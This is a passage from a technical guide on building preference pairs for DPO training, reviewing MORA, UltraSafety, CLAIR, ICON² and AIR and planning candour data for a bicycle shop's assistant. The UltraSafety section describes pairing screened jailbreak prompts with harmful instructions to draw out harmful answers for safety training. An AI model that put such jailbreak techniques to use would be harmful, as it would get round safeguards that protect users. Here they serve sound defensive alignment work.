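Huang and colleagues ran a more informative test by training Llama-3 with DPO on pairs selected from the 16, 32 or 64 samples. When they trained on the two dimensions in sequence, the models were at least 97.5 per cent harmless, but their helpfulness win rates were 39.6, 34.4 and 46.4 per cent for 16, 32 and 64 samples, all below the starting model's 50. The paper gives the average of the two measures at 32 samples as 63.14, but the average calculated from its columns is 66.14. The printed figure matches the average for a model trained only on safety, so it may be a copying error. With the correction, the averages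 are 69.7, 66.1 and 71.9.

With mixed training data, helpfulness stayed between 53.0 and 54.4 per cent. More sampling didn't solve the problem in these runs, though the rise of almost 7 points in sequential training suggests it had some effect.

### How MORA builds a pair

The method has five steps:

1. *Target mining* finds the prompts to rewrite. The model answers each safety prompt several times, and MORA keeps those with an average helpfulness score below 3.5.
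2. *Intent fusion* combines each of these with a randomly chosen helpful request. A language model writes four versions, each as a single message from one user.
3. In the *rollout* step, the model that is being trained writes eight responses to each version. Llama Guard marks them as safe or unsafe, and a general reward model gives each a number. MORA discards any version whose responses are all safe or all unsafe.
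4. *Max-margin selection* keeps the version with the widest gap between its best safe response and its worst unsafe one.
5. *Pairing* makes that safe response the chosen one and that unsafe response the rejected one.

In one of the paper's examples, a user wants a neighbour's legally parked car towed. MORA fuses this request with a question about the thinking errors that cognitive behavioural therapy tries to correct. One version complains about the parking, then turns to the therapy question with "Anyway". Under its instructions, the fusing model must vary the order of the two requests and keep them independent. It must also avoid role-play and other familiar jailbreak devices, so that the message resembles something an ordinary person might write.

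The formula for the gap, or margin, of a version $v$ is

$$M(v) = \max_{y\ \text{safe}} r(v,y) \;-\; \min_{y\ \text{unsafe}} r(v,y)$$

where $r$ is the score from the general reward model. Suppose one version draws safe responses with rewards of 2 and 5, and unsafe ones with rewards of 1 and 4. Its margin is $5-1=4$. If another version draws safe responses with rewards of 6 and 3, and unsafe ones with 3 and 5, its margin is $6-3=3$. MORA keeps the version with the margin of 4 and pairs the safe response that scored 5 with the unsafe one that scored 1. With more than two dimensions, "safe" becomes "acceptable on every dimension except the one being maximised".

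This rule favours pairs in which the safe response is also the better one over conflicting pairs. It also leaves out the unsafe response that scored 4, the tempting kind that a model most needs to learn to reject. Because the reward model scores overall quality, a wide margin may partly reflect differences in length or style.

### Results on three dimensions

In their main comparison, Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3 and Mistral models on harmlessness, helpfulness and truthfulness in sequence. For MORA, they replaced the ordinary safety data with 5,856 fused samples. The table compares MORA with DPO, SPO and OrthAlign. SPO optimises the dimensions in successive phases, and OrthAlign restricts updates for different dimensions to directions that don't interfere with each other. In each cell, the first figure is for training with UltraFeedback and the second is for training with HelpSteer2.

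| Model | Method | Harmless (%) | Helpful (%) | Truthful (%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | DPO | 52.7 / 51.9 | 70.9 / 72.9 | 67.0 / 66.5 | 63.6 / 63.8 |
| Llama-3 | SPO | 58.4 / 66.2 | 71.1 / 68.2 | 64.2 / 62.0 | 64.6 / 65.5 |
| Llama-3 | OrthAlign | 87.3 / 91.3 | 71.6 / 68.8 | 66.6 / 67.7 | 75.2 / 76.0 |
| Llama-3 | MORA | 99.7 / 99.9 | 76.6 / 72.5 | 72.5 / 71.0 | 83.0 / 81.1 |
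| Mistral | DPO | 27.1 / 39.2 | 72.9 / 73.2 | 66.6 / 66.0 | 55.5 / 59.5 |
| Mistral | SPO | 68.1 / 84.0 | 75.5 / 65.2 | 61.6 / 56.3 | 68.4 / 68.5 |
| Mistral | OrthAlign | 78.0 / 88.1 | 75.5 / 67.1 | 65.3 / 65.3 | 72.9 / 73.5 |
| Mistral | MORA | 99.2 / 90.0 | 82.0 / 82.1 | 69.4 / 66.0 | 83.5 / 79.4 |

MORA has the best average in all four settings, leading OrthAlign by 5 to 11 points. Harmlessness accounts for more than half of that lead in three of the settings. In the fourth, Mistral with HelpSteer2, most of the lead comes from helpfulness.

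In a separate test, Huang and colleagues varied the amount of MORA data. They first trained a model for helpfulness on UltraFeedback, then for safety on 10,000 SafeRLHF examples plus between 0 and 5,000 fused MORA examples. As they added more of these, harmlessness quickly rose above 97 per cent and stayed there, while the helpfulness win rate rose steadily to as much as 73 per cent.

Every fused prompt also contains an ordinary helpful request, so the added data gave the model up to 5,000 more examples of helpfulness during a phase that otherwise taught only safety. The apparent dose-response curve for rewriting may therefore reflect this extra helpfulness training. A fairer control would add the same helpful requests as separate prompts.

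### Whether the prompts made the difference

MORA changed the prompts, the responses and the selection rule together, and no experiment in the paper separates their effects. The appendix tests only the order of training. The runs with 16, 32 and 64 samples offer a partial comparison, because they used almost the same selection rule without rewriting the prompts. They reached 97.5 to 99.8 per cent on harmlessness, so the selection rule may be enough to explain MORA's scores there. Any benefit of rewriting is more likely to be in helpfulness, where those runs did badly. This comparison is rough, because the main results come from training on three dimensions, while those runs used two.

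The other close control is RSDPO, which samples several responses to each original prompt and pairs the two with the widest reward gap. With UltraFeedback, it averaged 72.1 for Llama-3 and 69.5 for Mistral, well behind MORA. But RSDPO doesn't require the chosen response to be safe, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the prompts either.

The harmlessness measure is another problem. It is the share of responses to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, that Llama Guard classifies as safe, so a model that refused every request would score extremely well. MORA's helpfulness scores show that its models don't refuse everything, but they could still refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. The paper doesn't test for this. Llama Guard also selected the training pairs, so the models may have learned its particular standards as well as safer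 behaviour.

MORA still traded some helpfulness for harmlessness. In the appendix, a model trained only for helpfulness had a win rate of 77.2 per cent, while MORA reached 73.2 per cent when helpfulness came last and 64.4 per cent when harmlessness came last. These are good results given that MORA's harmlessness was over 99 per cent.

The reason some prompts teach so little may lie partly in the model being trained rather than in the prompts. In *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) ranked UltraFeedback's prompts by the average reward of ten sampled responses. For an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, DPO on the hardest quarter gave a win rate of 24.2 per cent, against 29.5 for the same number of easier prompts. Neither picking the chosen response from 20 samples instead of 5 nor taking it from a 70-billion-parameter model clearly improved the result,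 which agrees with the view that more sampling can't make up for a poor prompt. But for the more capable Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gap almost vanished, at 34.3 against 34.8 per cent.

MORA's results justify trying fused prompts, but they don't show that one-sided prompts cause the trade-off. To test that, researchers would need to apply MORA's selection rule to both original and fused prompts, with the same number of pairs and the same helpful requests in each set.

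### A prompt plan for candour

The shop can borrow the idea of fusion, but candour needs a different kind of rewriting from safety. A dangerous request calls for refusal wherever it appears, whereas the right amount of doubt depends on what the assistant knows. If the new prompts contained only unanswerable questions, the model could learn to hedge about everything. A plan for 1,000 prompts might look like this:

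| Kind of prompt | Example | A candid response | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | My brake pads look thin. Can I ride 60 km on Sunday? | Explains what it can't see and how to check | 250 |
| Fact supplied | My brake pads are down to 0.5 mm and the maker's minimum is 1 mm. Can I ride 60 km on Sunday? | Says no, replace them first | 250 |
| Rough estimate | How many kilometres will my chain last? | Gives a range and its confidence in it | 150 |
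| Settled answer | Which way do I turn the left pedal to remove it? | Says clockwise, with no hedge | 200 |
| Mixed | Which way do I turn the left pedal to remove it, and will its bearings last until autumn? | Is firm about the thread and open about the bearings | 150 |

The missing-fact prompts can come from the old dataset. A language model then rewrites each one to supply the fact, which gives the shop two nearly identical questions that call for different levels of confidence. These pairs make it harder for the model being trained to learn a shortcut such as hedging whenever a customer mentions brakes. The mixed prompts are the closest to MORA's, and the settled ones can come from the shop's records. None of the rewritten prompts should include a phrase like "be honest if you don't know", because real customers rarely add one. A mechanic should read a sample to check that the questions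 sound natural and that the settled answers really are settled.

Next, the shop has its own model answer each prompt eight times and scores the responses with the candour rubric. A useful prompt should draw at least two responses that score 4 or 5 and at least two that score 1 or 2. A workable prompt can easily fail this test with only eight samples, so it is worth sampling more before discarding it. If one response in ten is candid, the chance of getting at least two candid ones is 19 per cent with eight samples and 61 per cent with 20. If candid responses still don't appear after more sampling, the question may be beyond the model for now.

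The shop should keep the settled questions even though they will fail the filter. An overconfident model will answer nearly all of them plainly, leaving too few bad responses. The shop should deliberately write needlessly hedged answers to fill that gap, because candour training is likely to make the model express too much doubt.

The shop should set aside some prompts for testing before it generates any training pairs. Each original prompt and its rewritten versions must go in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise the model could do well on the test because it was trained on another version of the same question.

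## Generating pairs of responses that differ on the new dimension

The shop now has prompts that should draw both candid and overconfident answers. Next it needs pairs of answers that differ in candour and, as far as possible, nothing else. The simplest source is the eight answers its own model has already written for each prompt. If some score high on candour and others low, the shop can pair a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one, and both will be on-policy.

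A model that never learned a quality seldom shows it, so developers often have to create the difference between responses themselves. They can collect answers from several models, prompt one model to show the quality and then to avoid it, revise an existing answer, or steer a model's activations while it writes.

### Sampling from models of different quality

Guo and colleagues used a pool of models to build UltraSafety, their supplement to UltraFeedback. They worked in five steps:

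1. They took 1,000 harmful instructions from two existing collections, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct. From these examples, a language model wrote another 2,000.
2. They screened published jailbreak prompts by hand and kept 830.
3. They attached a jailbreak prompt to each instruction, so each one appears with three or four instructions on average.
4. Four models answered each combined prompt. The pool ranged from GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2 to weaker open models such as StarChat-Beta.
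5. GPT-4 rated each answer 1 if it was harmless and 0 if it was harmful.

A pair needs one answer that does well on the new dimension and one that does badly, so the pool of models has to be varied. If four models each resist a given jailbreak 90 per cent of the time, independently of one another, only 34 per cent of prompts will produce both a harmless and a harmful answer. If two of the models instead resist 20 per cent of the time, 96 per cent of prompts will produce both.

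The ratings are too coarse to distinguish a curt refusal from one that offers a safe alternative. Both score 1, so the labels can't teach a model which is better. Elsewhere the paper describes the ratings as running from 1 to 10, which is inconsistent with this. The paper's harmlessness criteria also give the top rating only to answers that contain nothing false or misleading, so the rating partly measures truthfulness. A developer who wants harmlessness as a separate dimension would need to remove that requirement.

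Guo and colleagues combined UltraSafety with HH-RLHF when they trained for harmlessness, and they report no run with UltraSafety alone, so it's hard to tell how much it contributed to the results. The method also tends to draw its safe answers from a few cautious models, so a model trained on them may learn the phrases those models often use along with their caution.

### Taking the label from the model that wrote the response

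If one model is reliably better than another, a developer could skip the ratings and always prefer the better model's answer. In *ZEBRA*, Jung, Park and Jung (2025) tried this with UltraFeedback's existing responses. They averaged each model's scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following, then preferred the response from the higher-scoring model. One version paired the strongest models available. Another paired models with similar benchmark profiles, on the theory that close comparisons teach finer distinctions, and a third combined both rules.

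Models trained on the strongest-model pairs averaged 0.31 on the final tests, the same as models trained on GPT-4's scores. The other two versions averaged 0.29. None of the differences was statistically significant, but that is weak evidence that the labels are equally good, because every version did badly. On MMLU, a four-option exam where random guessing averages 0.25, the models trained on GPT-4's scores reached 0.36 and the others scored between 0.30 and 0.34.

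Jung and colleagues put the cost of labelling 64,000 UltraFeedback prompts at $16,128 and the cost of their own method at zero. These figures leave out the cost of writing the responses and running the benchmarks. The ranking also oddly places the old answers from Google's Bard second in the pool, because Bard was no longer available and they gave it the scores of Gemini 1.5 Flash.

For a new dimension, the bigger problem is that a ranking by capability doesn't measure the quality the developer wants. ZEBRA's tests didn't cover factuality or ethical standards. The shop would have to rank models by candour, and even a correct ranking would mislabel some pairs. Suppose one model is candid in 70 per cent of its answers and another in 40 per cent. If their answers are independent, the first model's answer is more candid in 42 per cent of pairs and less candid in 12 per cent. The remaining 46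 per cent have no difference in candour to learn from.

Labels of this kind agree fairly well with a judge on overall quality. *PopAlign* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) checked samples of 200 pairs. GPT-4 preferred the answer from a 34-billion-parameter Yi model over the one from the 6-billion-parameter version in 88 per cent of cases. PairRM, a public reward model, agreed in 73 per cent.

Pairs with mostly correct labels can still make a model worse. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) used answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the rejected responses and answers from GPT-4 Turbo, a much stronger model, as the chosen ones. They tested on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. DPO on these pairs lowered Llama's score by an average of 6.9 points on one version and 4.4 on the other.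 Fine-tuning Llama on the GPT-4 Turbo answers alone raised its score by 0.5 and 2.7 points. The chosen answers were therefore useful, and the harm came from contrasting them with the rejected ones, since two independently written answers differ in many ways unrelated to quality.

Two mediocre answers can also form a useful contrast. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues estimate, based on rankings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, that models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80 per cent of UltraFeedback's winning responses. Imitating those winners should therefore help Llama little, and fine-tuning on them changed its scores by −1.6 and +0.4 points. DPO on the same winners paired with their losers did better, changing the scores by −0.7 and +2.9 points.

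*Delta learning* is the idea that the gap between two weak responses can improve a stronger model. These results fit the idea on one version of the test and are at best neutral on the other. They are still encouraging for the shop, because the chosen answer to the chain question needn't be excellent as long as it's clearly more candid than the rejected one.

### Prompting one model in opposite directions

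A single model can write both responses if its instructions differ. RLCD (2023) puts a short description of a good answer before one response and of a bad answer before the other. For harmlessness, the first description might be "(helpful, harmless)" and the second its opposite. The response written with the good description is labeled as preferred, so nobody has to judge the pair. The developers then remove the descriptions and train on the original prompt with the two responses.

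Wang and colleagues used RLCD's descriptions as one of six contrasts in PopAlign. The last two columns give the share of 200 pairs in which each evaluator preferred the intended winner.

| Contrast | Chosen response | Rejected response | GPT-4 (%) | PairRM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | Follows a description of a good answer | Follows a description of a bad one | 75.5 | 56.5 |
| Demonstration | Follows examples of good answers | Follows examples of bad ones | 76.5 | 65.5 |
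| Elicitive | The model first works out what would make a good answer | The model first works out what would make a bad one | 91.5 | 85.5 |
| Model size | From the 34-billion-parameter model | From the 6-billion-parameter model | 88.0 | 73.0 |
| Leaderboard | From Yi-34B-Chat | From the lower-ranked Vicuna-33B | 84.0 | 65.5 |
| Refinement | The model's second attempt | Its first attempt | 55.5 | 50.5 |

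The elicitive contrast performed best by a clear margin. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because the model plans a different contrast for each question, while a fixed prefix or set of examples pushes every pair into the same pattern. The refinement contrast was barely distinguishable from chance, because telling a model to improve its answer without saying how doesn't reliably produce a better one.

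Training the 6-billion-parameter model with DPO on all six kinds of pair raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 11.8 to 19.0 per cent, compared with 16.9 for RLCD and 15.8 for UltraFeedback's own labels. Fine-tuning on only the chosen responses from RLCD's pairs gave 10.3, which suggests that RLCD's gain came from the contrast between chosen and rejected responses, not from copying the larger model that wrote them.

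The results for harmlessness were much weaker. In direct comparisons with the PopAlign model, the untrained model won 48.4 per cent of the time, so training had hardly made the model safer. The RLCD model won only 35.9 per cent of its comparisons with the PopAlign model, which suggests that it had become less safe than the model it started from. Wang and colleagues explain that different prompts and models vary mostly in helpfulness. A simpler reason may be that they took their prompts from UltraFeedback, since even a model instructed to be harmful has little opportunity to be so when the question is harmless.

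Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) raise a more serious objection in *ICON²*. They generated some pairs with opposed system prompts (standing instructions that tell a model to be a good or a bad assistant) and others with their own steering method, then compared how often DPO ranked each kind correctly.

| Model | Source of pairs | Pairs ranked correctly after 100 steps (%) | After 600 steps (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 before DPO (%) | After DPO (%) |
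|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | Opposed prompts | 98 | 99 | 5.59 | 5.90 |
| Llama-3 8B | Steering | 68 | 86 | 5.59 | 16.07 |
| Qwen2 7B | Opposed prompts | 97 | 99 | 9.95 | 9.75 |
| Qwen2 7B | Steering | 71 | 85 | 9.95 | 17.24 |

With opposed prompts, the models ranked nearly every pair correctly within 100 steps, but their answers did not improve. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models had ranked the pairs by superficial cues. For instance, an assistant told to be helpful might open with "I'm happy to help!", while one told to be unhelpful might be curt. Sampling temperature, which controls how random the wording is, can create similar cues if it differs between the two responses.

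Another possible explanation is that a normal model gains little from learning to avoid answers it almost never writes. One of the paper's negative prompts asks for answers that are useless, fabricated, offensive and vague. The experiment can't distinguish this explanation from Chen and colleagues', but in both, the problem is that the rejected response is too easy to spot.

RLCD's gain of about five points in the PopAlign experiments shows that opposed instructions can help. The shop could avoid the worst of the problem by asking for realistic faults. The instruction "Give the customer a clear, confident answer" would produce something closer to response A, the mistake its assistant actually makes, while "Be dishonest" would produce caricatures.

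### Revising a response so that little else changes

Revision creates a pair by taking one answer and changing it only on the new dimension. In *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's researchers gave a model written principles and had it revise its own answers to make them safer. Meta's developers used human edits when they built Llama 3.1, though apparently to widen the gap in quality between the two versions rather than to keep them similar.

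In CLAIR (Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions), a method developed by D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, the model to be trained answers a prompt, and that answer becomes the rejected response. A stronger model then revises it with as few changes as possible, and the revision becomes the chosen response. In one example, Llama miscounted the Paris restaurants in a table, and GPT-4 Turbo corrected the number from two to three while keeping most of the answer's outline.

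The shop could revise response A, "It will last 5,000 kilometres, so don't think about it until then", into a new response D:

*It could last 5,000 kilometres, but wear varies, so check it monthly.*

Both versions have 12 words, and D no longer presents a guess as a fact. The *Jaccard similarity* roughly measures how alike two responses are by dividing the number of distinct words they share by the number that appear in either. A and D share 5 of 17, or 29 per cent. A and C share 4 of 34, or 12 per cent, so a model trained on C against A could learn from many more differences.

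To test whether this matters, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built four datasets from the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts and used each to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained with DPO and two objectives of their own. DPO only widens the gap in likelihood between the two responses, so both can become less likely. *APO-zero* makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. *APO-down* makes both less likely, but lowers the rejected one further, which makes sense when even the chosen response is worse than what the model normally writes. Each result in the table is the average change on the June and August 2024 versions of MixEval-Hard, in percentage points, over 18 checkpoints.

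| Source of the pair | Similarity (%) | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers from Llama, ranked by a judge | 39.1 | 0.6 / 2.7 | 0.0 / 2.2 | 1.6 / 3.1 |
| UltraFeedback's answers, with their existing scores | 18.1 | −0.7 / 2.9 | −2.0 / 1.3 | 0.6 / 3.5 |
| Llama's answer and GPT-4 Turbo's revision (CLAIR) | 43.1 | −1.7 / 2.8 | 2.9 / 4.4 | −5.2 / −3.6 |
| Llama's answer and a separate GPT-4 Turbo answer | 24.4 | −6.9 / −4.4 | −2.7 / −12.0 | −12.5 / 0.2 |

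The last two rows are the most informative because the stronger model supplied every chosen response in both, and they differ mainly in whether it started from Llama's answer. With DPO, revising Llama's answer scored 5.2 points higher on the June version and 7.2 points higher on the August one. This is good evidence that differences unrelated to quality meaningfully hurt performance.

The CLAIR experiment is weaker evidence that everyone should use the method. With ordinary DPO, training on revisions did worse on the June version of the test than training on two of Llama's own answers ranked by a judge, and about the same on the August version. Revisions came out ahead with only one of the three objectives in the table, APO-zero. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues observed that DPO first raises the probability of the chosen response and later lowers it, which is unhelpful when that response is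 better than anything the model would have written. Their headline gain of 7.65 points on the June version comes from the best of 18 checkpoints, picked by its score on the same test, so the averages are a safer guide.

The revisions weren't small either. Turning a CLAIR response into its partner takes 1,108 single-character edits on average, compared with 1,258 for two of Llama's own answers. GPT-4 Turbo was told to improve clarity, correctness and engagement, which leaves a lot of room for rewriting. The trained models also wrote longer answers, by 966 characters with DPO and 520 with APO-zero. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which corrects for length, the judged pairs did better than CLAIR, with a best gain of 7.6 points compared with 5.1.

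A reviser for candour should therefore have a narrower task than CLAIR's. The shop would instruct it to change only how firmly the answer states each claim, and to keep the length within about 10 per cent of the original.

The shop should also have the reviser make some answers worse, as well as improving others. In CLAIR, every chosen response is a GPT-4 Turbo revision and no rejected one is, so the reviser's style appears only in chosen responses. If the shop also has the reviser make candid answers overconfident, that style will appear just as often in rejected responses. For settled questions, the reviser can add needless doubt to a plain, correct answer.

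### Steering the model's internal activations

Chen and colleagues' method, ICON², changes a language model's internal state while it writes. Each layer of the model represents every token (a word or piece of a word) as a long list of numbers, called an *activation*. ICON² looks for a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a quality such as honesty, then shifts the activations along it.

To find the direction, they give the model 1,024 instructions twice, once after "You are an honest assistant" and once after "You are a dishonest assistant". For each instruction, they record the activation at the last token in every layer and subtract the dishonest version from the honest one. A standard statistical technique, principal component analysis, then finds the direction in which these differences vary most. If $u$ is that direction in a given layer and $z$ is the activation for a token,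 the steered activation is

$$\hat z = z + \gamma u$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength. Chen and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.1$ for the chosen response and $-0.05$ for the rejected one, in layers 10 to 20. The model writes each response once, with no instruction to be good or bad.

At a strength of $-0.05$, a reward model preferred the chosen response in 93.5 per cent of pairs. At $-0.5$ the figure was 99.8 per cent, but the rejected responses were so poor that the contrast was trivial. At positive strengths, average reward peaked at 0.1 and fell below its starting range by 0.3, because too strong a push damaged the text. Chen and colleagues found that 100 prompts and under an hour of computing on one graphics processor (GPU) were enough to choose the settings.

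Making data for Llama-3 cost about $149, compared with $270 for sampling five responses to each prompt and ranking them with a reward model. The full method raised the model's AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate from 5.6 to 23.2 per cent, while sampling and ranking raised it to 16.5. But the full method also generates and filters its own prompts, and when Chen and colleagues gave both methods the same 20,000 filtered prompts, its lead shrank to two points (18.0 against 16.0). With newer Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 14 billion parameters, the method beat the best alternative by less than half a point.

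These tests all measure general quality. Although ICON² has separate directions for honesty and harmlessness, the experiments don't measure whether steered pairs made the models more honest or less harmful, so the evidence is only indirect for a shop that wants candour. The directions also come from opposed prompts, which Chen and colleagues warn against. If "honest" and "dishonest" instructions change the model's tone as well as its honesty, the direction will include some of the change in tone. The much slower rise in ranking accuracy suggests that less of this change reaches the pairs, but the shop would still need to check them.

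### Confounds within a pair

A *confound* is a feature that differs between the chosen and rejected responses along with the quality that developers want to teach. Any difference between the responses can help reduce the DPO loss, and simple differences are usually easier to learn. For example, if the candid response in every pair is also longer, the model may just learn to write longer responses.

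The three answers about the bicycle chain have this problem. A has 12 words and a candour score of 1. B has 18 words, C has 30, and both score 5. The two pairs that can teach candour are B over A and C over A, and in both the preferred answer is longer and is the only one that contains the word "I". A model can't distinguish the candour the shop wants from length or the use of "I" using these pairs alone.

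Response D helps, because it is candid, has the same length as A and doesn't use "I". The shop also needs an answer that is long and overconfident, which it can get by padding A to make response E:

*It will last 5,000 kilometres. I have never seen a commuter chain wear out before that, whatever the weather, so don't think about it until then.*

E has 26 words and a candour score of 1. With D scored at 4, six pairs now have a large gap in candour.

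| Pair (candid response first) | Words | Would "prefer the longer" be right? | Would "prefer the one with 'I'" be right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 18 and 12 | Yes | Yes |
| C over A | 30 and 12 | Yes | Yes |
| D over A | 12 and 12 | No difference | No difference |
| B over E | 18 and 26 | No | No difference |
| C over E | 30 and 26 | Yes | No difference |
| D over E | 12 and 26 | No | No |

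Neither shortcut works on the whole set any longer, while the candour score picks the right answer every time.

On a full dataset, the shop can first count how often the longer response wins, then fit a simple classifier to features that carry little meaning, such as length, punctuation and opening words. If the classifier predicts the labels almost perfectly, the model can learn to rely on the same features. Words such as "probably" need more care, because people use them to express doubt. The settled questions keep the model from simply favoring hedged answers, because the candid answer to those questions is the one without a hedge.

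A second check, after a trial training run, is to compare the model's accuracy on test pairs where the candid response is longer with its accuracy on pairs where it is shorter. Suppose the candid response is longer in 85 per cent of the shop's test pairs, and the model ranks 95 per cent of those pairs correctly but only 40 per cent of the rest. The model has mostly learned to prefer longer responses, yet its overall accuracy is still 87 per cent because the test pairs have the same bias as the training pairs. A jump to nearly perfect accuracy in the first hundred steps, as in Chen and colleagues' runs with opposed prompts, is another reason to look closely.

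Discarding pairs until the lengths balance works, but it wastes data. If the candid answer is longer in 340 pairs and shorter in 60, the shop would keep only 120 pairs. It is usually better to have the reviser write shorter candid answers and longer overconfident ones.

### Choosing a method

It makes sense for the shop to first pair its own model's answers wherever they already differ enough, then use revision in both directions for the remaining prompts. Both methods keep at least one response close to what the assistant would really say to a customer. Steering is worth trying if the shop can run the model on its own machines, since commercial APIs rarely expose activations. Whichever method it uses, the shop should have a judge score both responses for candour, because the intended difference doesn't always appear.

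| Method | Cost of a pair before any checks | On-policy fit | Contrast on the new dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated samples from the target model | Several responses, each with a score | Good for both responses | Often small or absent |
| Several models with ratings (UltraSafety) | Four responses and four ratings per prompt | Poor | Large, but mixed with differences in style |
| Label from the model's identity (ZEBRA) | Two responses, or none if they already exist | Poor | Right only on average, and only if the ranking measures the new dimension |
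| Opposed prompts (RLCD, PopAlign) | Two responses | Fair if the target model writes both | Large, but often superficial |
| Revision (CLAIR) | One response and one revision, usually by a stronger model | Good for the original, weaker for the revision | The most targeted, though revisions can add length |
| Steering (ICON²) | Two responses, plus a one-off search for the direction | Fairly good for both | Adjustable, but with little direct evidence beyond general quality |

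## Labelling the pairs and handling conflicts with the old dimensions

A judge can label a pair for candour by scoring each response separately against the rubric and preferring the one with the higher score, or by reading both responses together and picking the more candid one. Direct comparison makes small differences easier to see, but it also makes judges easier to mislead.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, had four open models judge pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of test conversations. Another model then rewrote each losing answer to sound more assertive, more long-winded or more flattering. When the judges evaluated the pairs again, they changed their verdict in about 35 per cent of cases if they compared the answers directly, and in about 9 per cent if they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7. Rewriting for assertiveness alone gave almost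 the same figures. An assertive tone is irrelevant to most criteria, but a judge of candour that favoured it would reverse the labels.

Separate scores may be this stable partly because they are coarse. Tripathi and colleagues also tested pairs that followed formatting instructions equally well and differed only in style, so a tie was the right answer. The separate scores tied in 85 to 93 per cent of cases, while direct comparison gave a tie in only 2 to 7 per cent, although the judges could choose one. But a judge that gives nearly every response a 6 would also rarely change its verdict, and it would be useless for labelling.

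*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found a similar problem with forced choices. When two small OpenAI models scored competing responses on a ten-point scale, the average scores differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points, and neither difference was statistically significant. The same models still picked winners in direct comparisons, and often picked a different one when they repeated the comparison.

Scoring responses separately also takes fewer judge calls than comparing them in pairs. Eight responses to the chain question need eight scores, but they form 28 pairs, or 56 comparisons if the judge compares each pair in both orders. Sorting can't safely reduce that number because, as *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) points out, a judge's preferences can be circular: it may rank A above B, B above C and C above A.

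### Swapped order, a minimum margin and a human check

Direct comparison is still useful as a second check on close pairs, provided the judge sees each pair in both orders. A judge that always prefers the first response will contradict itself after the swap, so developers can discard the pair. The swap is less effective against random errors, because a judge that picks at random will choose the same response twice in half of all cases, and those pairs will look reliable.

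A minimum margin removes more of the noise. Suppose the judge's candour score is one point too high for a tenth of responses, one point too low for another tenth and correct for the rest. Two equally candid responses will then get different scores 34 per cent of the time, but scores two points apart only 2 per cent of the time. With a minimum margin of two points, the shop would keep B over A and D over A, and discard the pair C and D, whose scores differ by one point.

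People should then check a sample without seeing the judge's labels. The shop's mechanics might check 100 pairs with a gap of two points and 100 with a larger gap, and disagree with the judge on 14 of the first group and 2 of the second. Raising the minimum gap to three points would remove most of these errors. The mechanics should also check whether the errors favor one kind of response. If the judge preferred the more assertive response in 12 of the 14, the rubric or the judge needs changing, because a larger minimum gap won't fix a consistent bias.

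### AIR's controlled tests

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, tested several of these choices separately. They collected responses from an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model that had no preference training and from a pool of other open models. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, acting as the judge, scored the responses from 0 to 9. The researchers then trained the Tulu model with ordinary DPO, changing only one part of the data between runs. The first test compared ways of instructing the judge.

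| Annotation method | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 34.03 |
| Separate scores, short instructions | 43.45 |
| Pairs, short instructions | 41.47 |
| Pairs, with an explanation | 41.75 |
| Pairs, with general guidelines | 41.30 |
| Pairs, with general guidelines and an explanation | 41.23 |
| Pairs, with fine-grained guidelines and an explanation | 40.33 |

Scoring each response separately beat the simplest pairwise method by about two points. He et al. conclude that simple instructions work best, but they tried guidelines only with pairs, and a language model wrote the fine-grained guidelines for each task. The benchmarks also measured general ability. A judge can assess overall quality without a definition, but it needs one for candour, so these results support keeping the rubric short but not dropping it.

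The Llama judge produced better training data than a specialised reward model, by 1.4 points, even though the reward model scored 94.3 on RewardBench and Llama only 84.0. A single score generated without random sampling also beat the average of five randomly sampled scores, by 1.9 points. He et al. attribute the second result to noise from random sampling. Another possible reason is that averaging turns ties into tiny gaps, which then become training pairs.

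Pairs whose two responses scored 2 or 3 points apart did best, beating pairs with a 1-point gap by 1.29 points and pairs with a gap of 4 or more by 5.42. The quality of the chosen response mattered more. Pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 did 9.35 points better than pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less, with a similar mix of gaps in both groups.

The shop should apply the upper limit on gaps to overall quality, not to candour. In AIR, a gap of 4 or more probably means that one response is plainly bad, so the model learns little from rejecting it. A and D, by contrast, are three points apart on a five-point candour scale but otherwise very similar.

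Pairing one of the model's own responses with one from another model worked better than taking both from the same kind of source, but only when either response could win. The average on three benchmarks was 29.39 with mixed winners, 23.37 when the model's own response always won, and 15.88 when it always lost, which is below the untrained model's 16.87. This strongly supports having a reviser make some answers worse as well as improve others.

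To choose prompts, He and colleagues measured the variance of scores across responses from five models. Prompts with a variance of at most 1.5 did best, scoring 2.2 points higher than prompts that two judges had rated as high quality. This seems to contradict the preference-variance experiments of Guo, Li and colleagues, in which high-variance prompts did better, possibly because AIR's models differed greatly in ability, so a high variance could mean that one of them had failed outright. Low-variance responses can still provide a useful contrast. For example, scores of 6, 7, 8, 8 and 9 have a variance of about 1 but include gaps of 2 and 3. The shop could reasonably look for prompts whose responses are similar in overall quality but far apart in candour, though nobody has tested that combination.

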